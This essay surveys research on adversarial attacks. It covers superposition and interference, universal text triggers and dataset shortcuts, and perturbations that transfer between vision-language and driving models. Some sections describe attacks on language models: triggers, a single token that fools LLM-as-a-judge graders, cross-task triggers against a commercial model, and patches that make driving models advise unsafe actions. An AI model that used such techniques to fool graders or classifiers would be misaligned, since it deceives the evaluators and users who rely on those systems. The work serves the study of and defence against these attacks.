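Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested both ideas on a task with a known right answer. Each input is a list of numbers, mostly zeros, divided into one block per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. The researchers could recompute the correct class after every perturbation, and they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed but the correct class didn't.

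Each network has two linear steps. It compresses the input $x$ into $h = W_e x$, then computes a score $w_c \cdot h$ for each class $c$, where $w_c$ is row $c$ of a second matrix, $W_d$. Because $h$ has fewer dimensions than there are classes, the class directions $w_c$ have to overlap. The networks still classified more than 95% of inputs correctly.

To move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, an attacker has to increase the difference between the two scores. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes this difference by

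$$(w_k - w_j) \cdot W_e\,\delta = \delta \cdot W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

For a given Euclidean norm, the change is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the vector it multiplies, so the best perturbation is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

In the trained networks, each block entered $h$ along a direction close to its class direction. The perturbation therefore changes each block, including those that belong to neither class, in proportion to the overlap between the block's class direction and $w_k - w_j$.

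The best perturbation depends on how the class directions are arranged. In a simple example, three classes share two dimensions, with one input per class, and classes 1 and 2 have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If class 3 has direction (0.71, 0.71), the best perturbation for moving an input from class 1 to class 2 is proportional to (−1, 1, 0), which leaves the input for class 3 unchanged. If class 3 has direction (0.71, −0.71), the best perturbation is proportional to (−1, 1, −1.41), which changes the input for class 3 the most. Both networks use the same two dimensions, so the number of dimensions does not determine which perturbation works.

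Stevinson and colleagues compared the perturbations given by the formula with those found by projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random vectors scored about zero.

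This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, so an attack that follows gradients should roughly match it whether or not the directions overlap. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also caution that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

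The more informative experiments changed the amount of overlap. When the researchers gave the network one dimension per class, it learned class directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. A perturbation could change such a network's answer only by changing which block had the largest total, which also changed the correct answer.

With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. More classes might make the task more fragile for other reasons, but wider networks with five dimensions still had 87.2% accuracy under attack for ten classes, which suggests that crowding matters more.

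In another test, the researchers forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not perturb that class's block, as the formula predicts.

### One perturbation for every input of a class

Stevinson and colleagues studied input-specific attacks, but their formula for the best perturbation in the linear network doesn't include the input $x$. The same perturbation is therefore best for moving any input of class $j$ to class $k$, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves. If the same holds in deep networks, interference could help explain universal perturbations as well.

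The perturbation is universal because the network is linear, and it would still be universal if the directions were at right angles. Superposition matters because it lets the perturbation cause an error without changing the correct answer. In the second three-class example, a perturbation of norm 0.1 raises class 2's score relative to class 1's by 0.2. Half of this increase comes from real evidence, since the perturbation lowers class 1's input and raises class 2's. The other half comes from lowering class 3's input, which has no bearing on whether class 2 beats class 1.

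A single vector can also push inputs from every class toward the same label. In the pentagon, a perturbation proportional to $W_e^{\top} w_1$ changes the five scores in the ratio 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so the score for class 1 rises relative to the other four. This resembles the dominant labels reported in 2016, but it doesn't show that interference caused them.

In the linear network, the best universal perturbation for a pair of classes is identical to the best input-specific one. But Park and colleagues found that new networks learn far more from input-specific perturbations than from universal ones, so the difference must come from something the linear network leaves out.

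In a deep network, the fixed matrix $W_e$ gives way to the Jacobian $J(x)$ of the last hidden layer, and the best small perturbation becomes

$$\delta \propto J(x)^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

The difference between the class directions is still the same for every image, but the Jacobian maps it to a different pattern of pixels for each one. A universal perturbation then exists only if these patterns are similar enough across images. Even for one image, the formula holds only while the Jacobian stays roughly constant, and measurements by Szymkowiak and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations are too large to keep it so.

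Stevinson and colleagues also tested a nonlinear version of their network, and its cosine similarities were 0.96 and 0.92, the same as before. However, they added the nonlinear step only after the class scores, so the path from the input to $h$ remained linear, and the experiment doesn't test whether a varying Jacobian would break the universality.

### How correlated data gives networks the same weakness

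Two networks can have the same weakness even if their activations look different. If a second network's directions are a rotated copy of the first's, every angle between them is unchanged. With $Q$ for the rotation, the second network's best perturbation is

$$(QW_e)^{\top}(Qw_k - Qw_j) = W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity. An attacker who computed a perturbation for the first network could use it on the second without changing anything.

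Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tend to be active together to see when training produces such copies. In the first version of the data, all inputs were independent. In the second, whenever an input in one class was active, so was its partner in another class. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbouring classes were often active together. They trained ten networks on each version from different random starts and compared the angles between class directions for all 45 pairs of networks. The table gives the average correlation between the cosines of these angles for two network sizes, and the share of attacks that transferred.

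| Data | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Attacks that transferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5 |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33 |
| Ring | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98 |

Independent data allows many arrangements that work equally well, so each network learns a different one. The ring allows little variation apart from rotation. All the networks had to find the class with the largest total, yet almost no attacks transferred between those trained on independent data, so learning the same task was not enough to give them the same weakness. This limits Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier.

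Stevinson and colleagues suggest that when features often occur together, networks keep them at wide angles to reduce interference. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that correlated features can also end up close together, because their interference is useful. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so when "December" is active, a little interference on "Christmas" improves the reconstruction. The months formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months in which people use them.

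The arrangement also depended on the network's width. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used 12 features whose correlations formed a ring. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, while those with six to ten put them in pairs of opposite directions. If attacks transfer because networks arrange their features in the same way, they might transfer less easily between networks of very different widths, but neither study tested that.

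### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

An image classifier's class directions are easy to find because they are the rows of its last weight matrix. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and inserted a layer of two, three, five or ten dimensions just before the class scores. They then attacked each image separately, changing each pixel by at most 2 gray levels.

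For each successful attack, they used the gradients of the class scores with respect to the pixels to calculate how far the perturbation pushed every score. They compared this with the change that the overlaps alone predict, which for class $c$ is $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, where $s$ is the original class and $t$ is the wrong one. They left out $s$ and $t$ because including them would have inflated the agreement. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted.

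The table gives the average correlation between the two sets of numbers, along with the networks' accuracy on three kinds of image. The corrupted images had ordinary defects such as blur, noise or simulated bad weather.

| Dimensions before the class scores | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the overlaps | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on clean images (%) | 57.6 | 78.2 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
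| Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | 50.2 | 66.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 11.5 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 13.8 |

The correlation falls as the layer gets wider, as the interference account predicts. It also fell on three other image datasets, for example from 0.61 to 0.34 on CIFAR-100.

The two quantities agree partly because of how they are defined. By the chain rule, the gradient calculation measures how far the perturbation moves the narrow layer's activations along each class direction, so both sets of numbers come from comparing a vector with the same class directions. In two dimensions, a successful attack has to move the activations roughly from the original class toward the wrong one, which leaves little room for the quantities to disagree. The result supports the claim that overlaps determine an attack's side effects on other classes, but it provides less evidence about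 why the attack is possible.

Giving the model one dimension per class stopped every attack in the artificial task, but not in the vision transformers. There, it reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 but left accuracy under attack at 13.8% (last row of the table). Overlap therefore can't be the main reason these networks were easy to fool.

Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue against another explanation, that narrow networks are worse at everything. Accuracy on corrupted images rose and fell with accuracy on clean ones, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. This is a fair point, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Interference could still occur in earlier layers, between features that have no labels, and the researchers leave that mostly to future work.

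They also tested whether overlap can arise without a specially narrowed layer. Weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights, tends to make a network use fewer dimensions. In vision transformers with 384 dimensions, increasing the weight decay reduced the number needed to capture 95% of the variation in activations from 29 to six. The correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This suggests ordinary training choices can affect the form an attack takes. They didn't report whether stronger weight decay also made the networks easier to fool.

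Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts arranged their classes in similar ways, with "cat" close to "dog", for example. But the similarity disappeared when the researchers started from a vision transformer pretrained on about 15 million ImageNet images. It classified nearly all the CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its class directions were about equally far apart, in an order that varied between runs. Stevinson and colleagues think the shared arrangement reflects which classes a network confuses, so nothing favours one arrangement over another in a network that confuses none. If so, interference between class directions would explain less about transfer as classifiers improve, though unlabelled features in earlier layers could still have a common arrangement.

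### Whether robust networks have less overlap

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They used toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and controlled superposition by varying how often the features were active. Networks that represented more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs. Activating one feature in a pair pushes the other below zero, and the network discards negative values.

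They then trained networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs, a form of adversarial training. These networks represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. The networks were also often more robust than the number of features alone would predict, which suggests that robustness depends on how the features are arranged as well as how crowded they are.

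Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined which features such networks lose under adversarial training. He made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, to imitate robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, the experiment shows that adversarial training discards features that a small perturbation can overwhelm. It can't show that the non-robust features of photographs are weak in the same sense.

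Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis had to estimate superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, small separate networks that researchers train to break a layer's activations down into features. An autoencoder turns the activations $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and uses $z$ to rebuild the activations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

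ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate feature direction, and each number in $z$ is the strength of that feature. In one common version, training minimizes

$$\|h - h'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features at once. Another version simply keeps the $k$ largest numbers in $z$ and sets the rest to zero.

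Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders of the second kind on four ResNet18 networks, one ordinary and three that others had trained to resist increasingly strong attacks. With $k$ set to 8, 16 or 32, the autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for the more robust networks. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer that holds fewer features should be easier to describe with a fixed number of them.

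Reconstruction error is only a proxy for the overlap between features, or superposition, because activations can be easy to rebuild for other reasons. If all of a layer's activations lay close to a single line, one direction would rebuild them almost perfectly, regardless of the angles between the network's features. Adversarial training might simplify activations in a similar way without reducing superposition. Gorton and Lewis write that they couldn't think of any change that would lower the error without reducing superposition. Shi and colleagues consider such confounding factors untested.

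The autoencoders also had more active features on attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet18, a strong multi-step attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, while a weaker single-step attack raised it only to 128. Interference would produce an increase like the one under the strong attack, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also need more features to describe activations unlike those in its training data.

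Another measure gives a less consistent picture. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but counted "effective" features according to how evenly activity is divided among them. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity, the count is

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}.$$

Four equally active features count as 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, the count is about 1.2.

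By this measure, adversarial training sometimes reduced the number of features and sometimes increased it. In small networks, it raised the count by up to a factor of two when there were two classes and cut it by up to 60% when there were ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late ones.

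Bereska and colleagues conclude that these results contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. If the measure is sound, the results rule out the prediction that robust training always leaves fewer features. Interference could still be a cause, because the count doesn't measure the angles between features, and a network could become more robust by rearranging its features instead of dropping them. The measure also depends on the quality of the autoencoder, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks, not as a literal count.

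Stevinson and colleagues say their experiments show superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary, and that it may be secondary in networks with spare capacity. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it could be the primary cause. But they concede that other causes may contribute, and that they can't tell how much superposition contributes in real networks without a way to change it directly. Bereska and colleagues propose an experiment that could help, in which researchers would limit superposition through a network's design and then measure the network's robustness.

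## Trigger words that exposed shortcuts in text classifiers

Interference explains shared weaknesses by how networks arrange their features. In text classifiers, there is a simpler explanation, which is that some words in the training data predict the label. Researchers can find these words by counting.

A pixel can get slightly brighter, but there is no slightly different version of a word. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, therefore left each text as it was and attached a trigger, a fixed word or sequence of words, to the front. They looked for the trigger $t$ that minimizes

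$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde{y},\, f(t;x))\big].$$

Here $f(t;x)$ is the model's output for the trigger followed by text $x$, and the loss $L$ is high when the model assigns a low probability to the target label $\tilde{y}$. Averaging the loss over many texts makes the trigger universal.

For text, a limit on the trigger's length replaces the limit on the perturbation's size. One classifier correctly classified 86.2% of positive film reviews. Adding one trigger word reduced this to 46%, adding three reduced it to 29.1%, and adding ten reduced it to 13%.

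The size limit on image perturbations also keeps the correct label from changing, but a length limit on text triggers doesn't. Adding "dreadful" to a positive review arguably makes it less positive. Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from these triggers, but the same problem occurs again in their best-known experiment.

### How the search picks a word

A text model first converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers. The search starts with "the" as the trigger and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding, averaged over a batch of texts. It then estimates how much the loss would change if another word replaced "the":

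$$(e' - e)\cdot \nabla L,$$

where $e$ is the embedding of "the" and $e'$ that of the new word.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, "the" is (0.1, 0.2) and the average gradient is (0.5, −1). Replacing "the" with "cat", at (0.5, 0.1), would raise the loss by an estimated 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.3. For "nobody", at (−0.3, 0.9), the estimated change is −0.4 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.9, so "nobody" is the better candidate because it would lower the loss.

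The estimate is rough because a replacement word's embedding can be far from the current one. The search therefore runs the model on the most promising candidates (40 of them in the next experiment) and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

### One word that turned entailment into contradiction

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

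Wallace and colleagues added one word to the front of every hypothesis in SNLI, a large collection of such pairs. They found the words by averaging the gradients of two models, ESIM and DA, and then tried them on a third, DA-ELMo, which they hadn't used in the search. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the words.

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
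| Entailment | none | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.6 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.5 | 13.6 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3 | 70.9 | 60.7 |

With "nobody" in front, DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. With "championship" in front, it labelled 98.40% of them as neutral, so the errors depend on the trigger word and aren't random. These models are long obsolete, but few later experiments show so clearly why a trigger works.

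### Word counts that predicted the triggers

For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) showed that these hypotheses contained clues to their labels. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and so couldn't judge whether it followed from the caption, was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

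The clues came from workers' effort-saving habits. To write an entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". To write a contradiction, they said the person in the photo was asleep, changed a dog to a cat or denied the whole scene. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labeled "contradiction". The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors".

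Gururangan and colleagues measured the clues by pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log \frac{p(\text{word},\text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}.$$

If a third of all hypotheses, and a third of those containing "table", are contradictions, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. If five-sixths of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions, the fraction is 2.5 and the PMI is 0.92. With three equally common labels, the fraction can't exceed 3. The researchers added 100 to every count to keep a word that occurred only once, in a contradiction, from reaching the top of the list.

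Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI this way and checked where their triggers ranked. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with "contradiction", and most of the other triggers ranked near the top for their target labels, but a few didn't. "Adoptive", a trigger for "neutral", ranked above only 27% of words, so word counts don't account for every trigger.

They then skipped the search and added words with high PMI for contradiction to entailment examples. DA's accuracy on these examples fell to 2.26% with "no" and 1.45% with "tv".

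The result for "tv" is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the result for "nobody". A person might also read a garbled hypothesis that starts with "nobody" as a denial, so it is debatable whether the model is wrong. The word "tv" doesn't negate anything, and it presumably signals contradiction because workers often wrote that people were watching television when the photo showed them doing something else.

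Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, found similar triggers without any data. They started with a row of "the"s and changed the words until a model assigned a label with high confidence, then used the resulting gibberish in place of real examples to search for triggers. One word found this way cut accuracy on SNLI entailments from 90.95% to less than 0.6%. The words that best predicted a label in the training data also appeared in the gibberish and worked as triggers themselves.

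Each of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI occurs in at most 3.2% of the dataset's contradictions, yet such a word can determine nearly every prediction when added to the input. Relying on a rare cue that almost always indicates the correct label barely raises the training loss, so training does little to reduce that reliance.

### Why contradictions resisted

The best triggers for contradiction examples lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect the models relied on a different clue for entailment, the number of words the hypothesis shares with the premise. Gururangan and colleagues had found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A fixed word can't increase the overlap with thousands of different premises, so no trigger can exploit this clue.

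This explains why triggers seldom changed the models' label from contradiction to entailment, but not why they seldom changed it to neutral. "Joyously" raised the share of contradictions that DA labelled neutral only from 10% to 29%. Part of the reason may be that the models were right to keep the label, since adding a detail to a contradiction normally leaves it a contradiction. Adding a detail to an entailment can properly make it neutral. For example, "A man is walking on a beach" entails "A man is outdoors" but not "A sad man is outdoors". A competent reader would therefore show some of the same asymmetry, and the experiment doesn't separate good reading from resistance to triggers.

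### The same shortcut in different models

DA-ELMo failed as badly as the two models that supplied the gradients, and the word counts explain why without reference to its internals. A program that only adds up how often each word occurs with each label in SNLI would learn that "nobody" indicates contradiction, and so would a deep network. The same trigger would therefore fool both, although the word-counting program has no activations and so no directions in them.

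Transfer is therefore poor evidence that models share an internal direction, because they may simply have learned the same rule from the same examples. The models could still share a direction, since correlated data can lead networks to arrange their features alike, but Wallace and colleagues didn't compare activations. Their held-out model was also a weak test of transfer because it differed from DA mainly in its embeddings.

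Triggers made for one classifier can also work on another trained on different data. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) made triggers for one sentiment classifier and tested them on another of the same design, trained on a different collection of film reviews. The second classifier's accuracy fell by 18 to 34 points. Film reviewers share a vocabulary, so the two collections probably contain many of the same clues.

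If a shortcut comes from the data, better data should at least partly remove it. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues repeatedly generated triggers for a sentiment classifier and added them to its training examples. This raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%, still well below the roughly 90% the classifier scored without triggers. The researchers also cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 38% by adding three words that were frequent in negative reviews. But one of those words was "bad", so the classifier's response isn't clearly a mistake.

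Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, had more success fooling language models that grade answers by comparing them with a reference solution. They replaced the whole answer with a fixed reply with no content, rather than attaching a trigger to it. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the word "Solution" as correct for 90.5% of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4o for 40.1% and Claude 4 for 5.9%. Newer models have since superseded all three.

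The smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted ten such replies 12.6% of the time on average. Training on 160,000 ordinary graded answers accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the rate to 1.1%. Adding 20,000 empty openings marked as wrong reduced it to 0.1%, although none of the tested replies was among them.

However, a link between one word and one label doesn't fully explain these errors. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt and left the reference solution and the same empty replies, the larger Qwen model's average error on those problems fell from 87.6% to zero.

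Wallace and colleagues had already found that the word-count explanation was incomplete for models that answer questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. A trigger containing the date "january 2014" made one such model give that date as the answer to 44.0% of "when" questions. The date alone did so for 28.6%. Surrounding it with words that often occur near the answers to "when" questions raised the rate to 29.1% at most, so the trigger's success must have depended on something else as well. When the researchers cut each question down to the word "when", a trigger succeeded every time, which suggests that the model was mainly selecting text that resembled a date.

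### The geometric hypothesis

In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) propose that a trigger that looks like gibberish produces activations in the same region as texts with the target meaning, so the model continues as if it had been given such a text.

The experiments covered three models, but the evidence for the hypothesis comes from only one. On DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, a trigger of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 0.4%. A 2019 trigger designed to make GPT-2 produce a certain kind of text drew that kind of text from OPT-350M, a different text generator. These results show that triggers work and can transfer between models. The researchers left the geometry of the sentiment classifier for later work.

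They measured the geometry on the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. For each trigger and each of many ordinary sentences, they averaged the last layer's activations over all tokens, which gave 768 numbers. They then used UMAP to reduce the number of dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points together. A trigger generally ended up closer to the texts it was meant to elicit than to sentences on other subjects. This held for triggers on three topics, with four distance measures and in up to 250 dimensions.

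The triggers for two of the topics, the flat-Earth theory and opposition to vaccines, were also close to sentences that argued the opposite. The model sometimes wrote in support of vaccination when given the trigger against it. The measurements therefore seem to reflect the topic more than the position taken on it. These triggers contained words about their topics, such as "earth", which alone might explain why they were close to sentences on the same subject.

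Another difficulty is that last-layer activations determine the next word, so a trigger that makes a model write about a topic will probably have last-layer activations like those for texts on that topic, however the trigger works. The closeness could result from the trigger's success rather than cause it. UMAP can also distort distances, as the researchers warn, so comparing the activations in the original 768 dimensions would have been a useful check.

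A better test would change the activations directly. If "nobody" works by moving activations in a certain direction, then cancelling that movement should restore the correct label, and producing it without the word should cause the error. Subhash and colleagues tried neither intervention, though researchers have since done similar experiments on refusal in safety-trained chat models. A positive result wouldn't contradict the word counts, which could explain why training created the direction.

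### A trigger that works across tasks

Current models still have this problem. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a developer's question about a text. They used nine collections of texts, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a news item is about sports. They tested triggers only on texts for which Jev had correctly and confidently answered "yes". The triggers could not contain words about the subject, so the correct answer stayed the same.

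For each collection, the researchers found a trigger using ten texts and then added it to other texts. These triggers changed the answer for 114 of 264 texts (43%), while a neutral note changed none. On other collections with different questions, the triggers changed an average of 18% of answers. One trigger, found with scientific papers and a question about computer science, changed 90–100% of answers on five other collections.

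One of those five questions was also about computer science, but the other four covered unrelated topics such as sports and outer space, so a link between a word and a topic can't explain the result. Jev wasn't obeying the triggers as instructions either. Plain commands to give the wrong answer never worked, and when the researchers repeated the test, a warning to ignore instructions in the text increased the number of changed answers from 122 to 155. Deleting a key word from the triggers or shuffling them removed nearly all the effect.

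Liu and colleagues conclude that Jev responds to surface patterns, which they compare to the shortcuts of older text models. The comparison is limited because "nobody" worked by itself, while Jev's triggers need particular words in a particular order. Jev's weights are not public, so the researchers couldn't check whether the triggers that work across tasks all move its activations in the same direction.

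## Perturbations that cross between vision-language models

A trigger can fool several text models because they learned from the same examples. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, may also share a component, since developers often build them around the same ready-made image encoder. When a perturbation made on one of these models also works on another, we need to know which parts the two share.

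### The parts of a vision-language model

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, describe a typical vision-language model as three networks in a row. The image encoder turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A projector converts these lists into the kind of embedding that a language model uses for words. The language model reads them together with the user's question and writes an answer. For an image $I$ and a text $T$, the answer is

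$$y = L\big(M(f(I)),\,T\big),$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $M$ the projector and $L$ the language model.

To change another model's answer, a perturbation must change the output of that model's encoder, and that change must carry through the projector and language model to the answer. If both models use the same encoder weights, the first condition holds automatically. A successful transfer then shows only that the second model's projector and language model pass the error on. Testing ten models built on one encoder therefore counts as only one test of whether encoders share a weakness, however different the language models are.

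Similar encoders raise a milder version of the problem. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reports that targeted perturbations transferred notably better between models with similar encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, than between other models. The 2016 perturbations likewise transferred best between classifiers of similar design.

### One perturbation for many encoders

Many vision-language models take their encoder from CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed universal perturbations on up to 64 CLIP encoders and tested them on nine others. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 12 gray levels. The researchers measured success as the relative fall in a model's score, so a drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts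 as 75%.

A perturbation made on one encoder lowered the scores of the nine unseen encoders by 48.4%, averaged over eight image collections. A perturbation made on 16 encoders lowered them by 69.2%, and one made on 64 lowered them by 75.6%. This increase is good evidence that the encoders share a weakness, because a perturbation that has to work on 64 encoders must rely on what they have in common rather than on the peculiarities of one.

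The nine encoders differ in design, and several groups trained them, but all learned to match pictures with captions. The weakness doesn't seem to be entirely peculiar to CLIP, although earlier work with input-specific perturbations found poor transfer between training methods. Perturbations from methods designed for ordinary image classifiers lowered the same scores by up to 50.8%, about as much as the perturbation made on a single CLIP encoder.

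Although the perturbations had no target, they also contained recognizable patterns, often resembling buildings and scraps of text. The patterns became clearer with more encoders. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures produced patterns that looked like those pictures, which suggests that the shared weakness comes partly from the training data. But the encoders matched the building-like patterns to unrelated concepts, such as cheese, so what people see in a perturbation doesn't show what a model detects in it.

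Huang and colleagues then tried the perturbations on four complete vision-language models whose encoders they had not used. The perturbation made on 64 encoders lowered caption quality by 64.1% for BLIP2 and 53.3% for OpenFlamingo, but by only 29.6% for LLaVA and 28.6% for MiniGPT-4. On one set of questions, MiniGPT-4's score fell by 4.0%. The second condition may explain some of this unevenness, since an error in the encoder doesn't always change the answer.

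Newer commercial models are vulnerable too. Zhang, Bai and colleagues used three CLIP encoders to make a separate perturbation for each photograph, and 81.7% of these perturbations spoiled GPT-5.4's caption, as judged by another model. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, tried something harder. They used one perturbation to steer a model's description of any photograph toward a chosen target image. On photographs not used to make the perturbation, their success rate beat that of the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0. These results show that the weakness matters in practice, but we can infer little from them about why models share it, because the companies don't disclose their encoders.

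The encoders apparently don't attend to the same parts of a picture. Zhang, Bai and colleagues ranked the patches of each picture by their importance to different models, then compared the top fifth for each pair of models. They measured overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random fifths would overlap by 0.04/0.36, or about 0.11. SigLIP, a CLIP variant, had an overlap of 0.16 with one CLIP encoder and 0.10 with another. LLaVA's overlap with a CLIP encoder was 0.11, which is what chance would give. Perturbations still cross between these models, so either such importance maps miss what matters or the common weakness doesn't depend on attending to the same places.

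### Driving models with related encoders

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, compared three models that give driving advice: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They used patches, which are conspicuous printed patterns rather than faint noise. In a driving simulator, they put a patch on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing or on a billboard beside a highway. The patch was meant to make the model recommend driving on toward a pedestrian or turning toward a barrier.

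The table gives the percentage of video frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action, first at the crossing and then on the highway.

| Patch made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 / 78.3 | 58.3 / 61.7 | 62.1 / 65.4 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 / 64.2 | 84.4 / 85.7 | 68.5 / 70.8 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 / 68.1 | 72.1 / 74.3 | 71.7 / 73.9 |

Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as a patch's success on another model divided by its success on the model it was made for. They report rates from 0.73 to 0.92, with averages of 0.815 at the crossing and 0.833 on the highway.

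Two of the published rates don't fit this definition. For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, the paper gives 0.85 and 0.87, but 72.1/71.7 and 74.3/73.9 are both about 1.01. Dividing by the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch instead gives the published figures. This affects the researchers' conclusion that OmniDrive's encoder, EVA-CLIP, partly isolates it from attacks made on the other two models. With the corrected rates, patches made for other models transfer best to OmniDrive. Their average transfer rate at the crossing is 0.89, compared with 0.82 for Dolphins and 0.81 for LeapVAD.

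This is less surprising given that all the encoders are related to CLIP. Huang and colleagues list EVA-CLIP as a variant of CLIP, and Fernandez and colleagues describe the other two encoders as CLIP-based. The comparison therefore can't show whether perturbations would cross to an unrelated encoder, although the researchers attribute 77–82% of the models' vulnerability to the encoder.

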